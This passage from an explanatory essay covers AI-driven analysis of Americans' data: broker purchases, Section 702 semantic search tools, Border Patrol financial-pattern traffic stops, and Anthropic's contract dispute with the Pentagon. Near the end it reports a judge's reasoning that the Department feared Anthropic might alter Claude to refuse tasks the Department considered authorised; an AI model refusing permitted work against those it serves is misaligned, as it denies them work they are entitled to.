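Government agencies can buy personal data from brokers, companies that collect and resell it. Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* decided whether an agency needs a warrant for records it buys. In practice, the need for someone to make sense of the records limited what agencies could do with them. A language model can connect a card payment, a location record and a search query that would mean little separately.

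Intelligence agencies also hold a great deal of text. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect messages from American companies and internet cables when the target is a foreigner abroad. A special court approves the general rules each agency follows but does not review individual targets. Agencies may not target Americans under this law, but they collect messages that Americans exchange with foreign targets. Separate rules govern how long they keep these messages and when an analyst may search them.

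*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, argues that AI has made the debate about these rules out of date. Reformers mostly want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collection for information about an American. But the note infers from partly redacted documents that the NSA and CIA have approval for tools resembling modern search engines. Older search engines list the documents that contain a given word, while newer ones use a language model to convert each document into numbers that represent its meaning. A search for "explosives" could then also find a message that mentions only fertiliser and timers.

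If the note is right, the software processes every message when it arrives, long before an analyst runs a search. Requiring a warrant for searches would not restrict that initial processing. The note's proposed test for automated steps is "human observability", which broadly means whether a person can see the result. Under this test, agencies could keep indexing messages by machine as long as the law controlled what analysts saw. Schneier would presumably object that the machine's reading is what makes mass spying possible.

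### Financial records and traffic stops

Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse Americans' financial activity and suggest drivers for local police to stop, according to 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (2026). The drivers are not suspects in any particular crime. Police stopped one of them, Kyle Olson, as he crossed Montana, supposedly because something obscured his license plate, and charged him with drunk driving.

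Olson learned the real reason from a document the government had to give him in the court case. According to Techdirt, a Border Patrol agent had written in it that databases showed "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". The agency defends the practice as a sensible way to find criminals. Techdirt objects that competent money launderers make their transactions look normal, so the method may mostly catch people whose finances are merely odd.

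The document describes an agent reviewing databases and does not show that a language model was used. A model would let the same team examine far more people, but it would not make unusual spending better evidence of a crime. Nobody has published an error rate for these stops. The best available hint is a deputy's remark about a 2022 stop in Texas, in which officers searched a driver named Schott and found nothing. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," the deputy said, according to Reason's *Mass surveillance is powering a new era of pretextual traffic stops* (2025).

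The law gives drivers little protection at the first step, because bank records still fall under the third-party doctrine. Courts can examine the stop itself, but only if they learn why it happened. Police who cite an obscured plate may never have to mention the financial analysis.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to allow "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,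 on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept this term.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But Common Dreams quotes him as saying that using it for mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values". In an earlier essay, which Yank-Jacobs quotes, Amodei had argued that AI could transcribe and interpret amounts of information that were once too large to sort through.

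Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the Department said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance but wanted to be able to use the models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic replied that the proposed contract contained "legalese" that would let the government ignore the safeguards whenever it liked.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as mass surveillance. According to Yank-Jacobs, The Atlantic reported that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card transactions and Google searches. If the Pentagon had bought such data legally, it could regard the analysis as ordinary intelligence work, while Anthropic could regard it as prohibited by its terms. A promise to obey the law does not settle this disagreement when the law has few rules about bulk analysis. But a contract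 that lets a supplier decide which lawful uses are acceptable gives a private company a say in questions that elected officials and courts normally decide.

On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Department then ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further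 review.

The Washington case was about which suppliers the Department may exclude, so it did not establish how far the government may go in analysing Americans' data. Patel doubted that refusals like Anthropic's could prevent mass surveillance. Wen and Li's results support that doubt, because two of their five most accurate setups used open-weight models. Both models are Chinese, so the Pentagon may not want them, but other governments and private investigators can use them freely.
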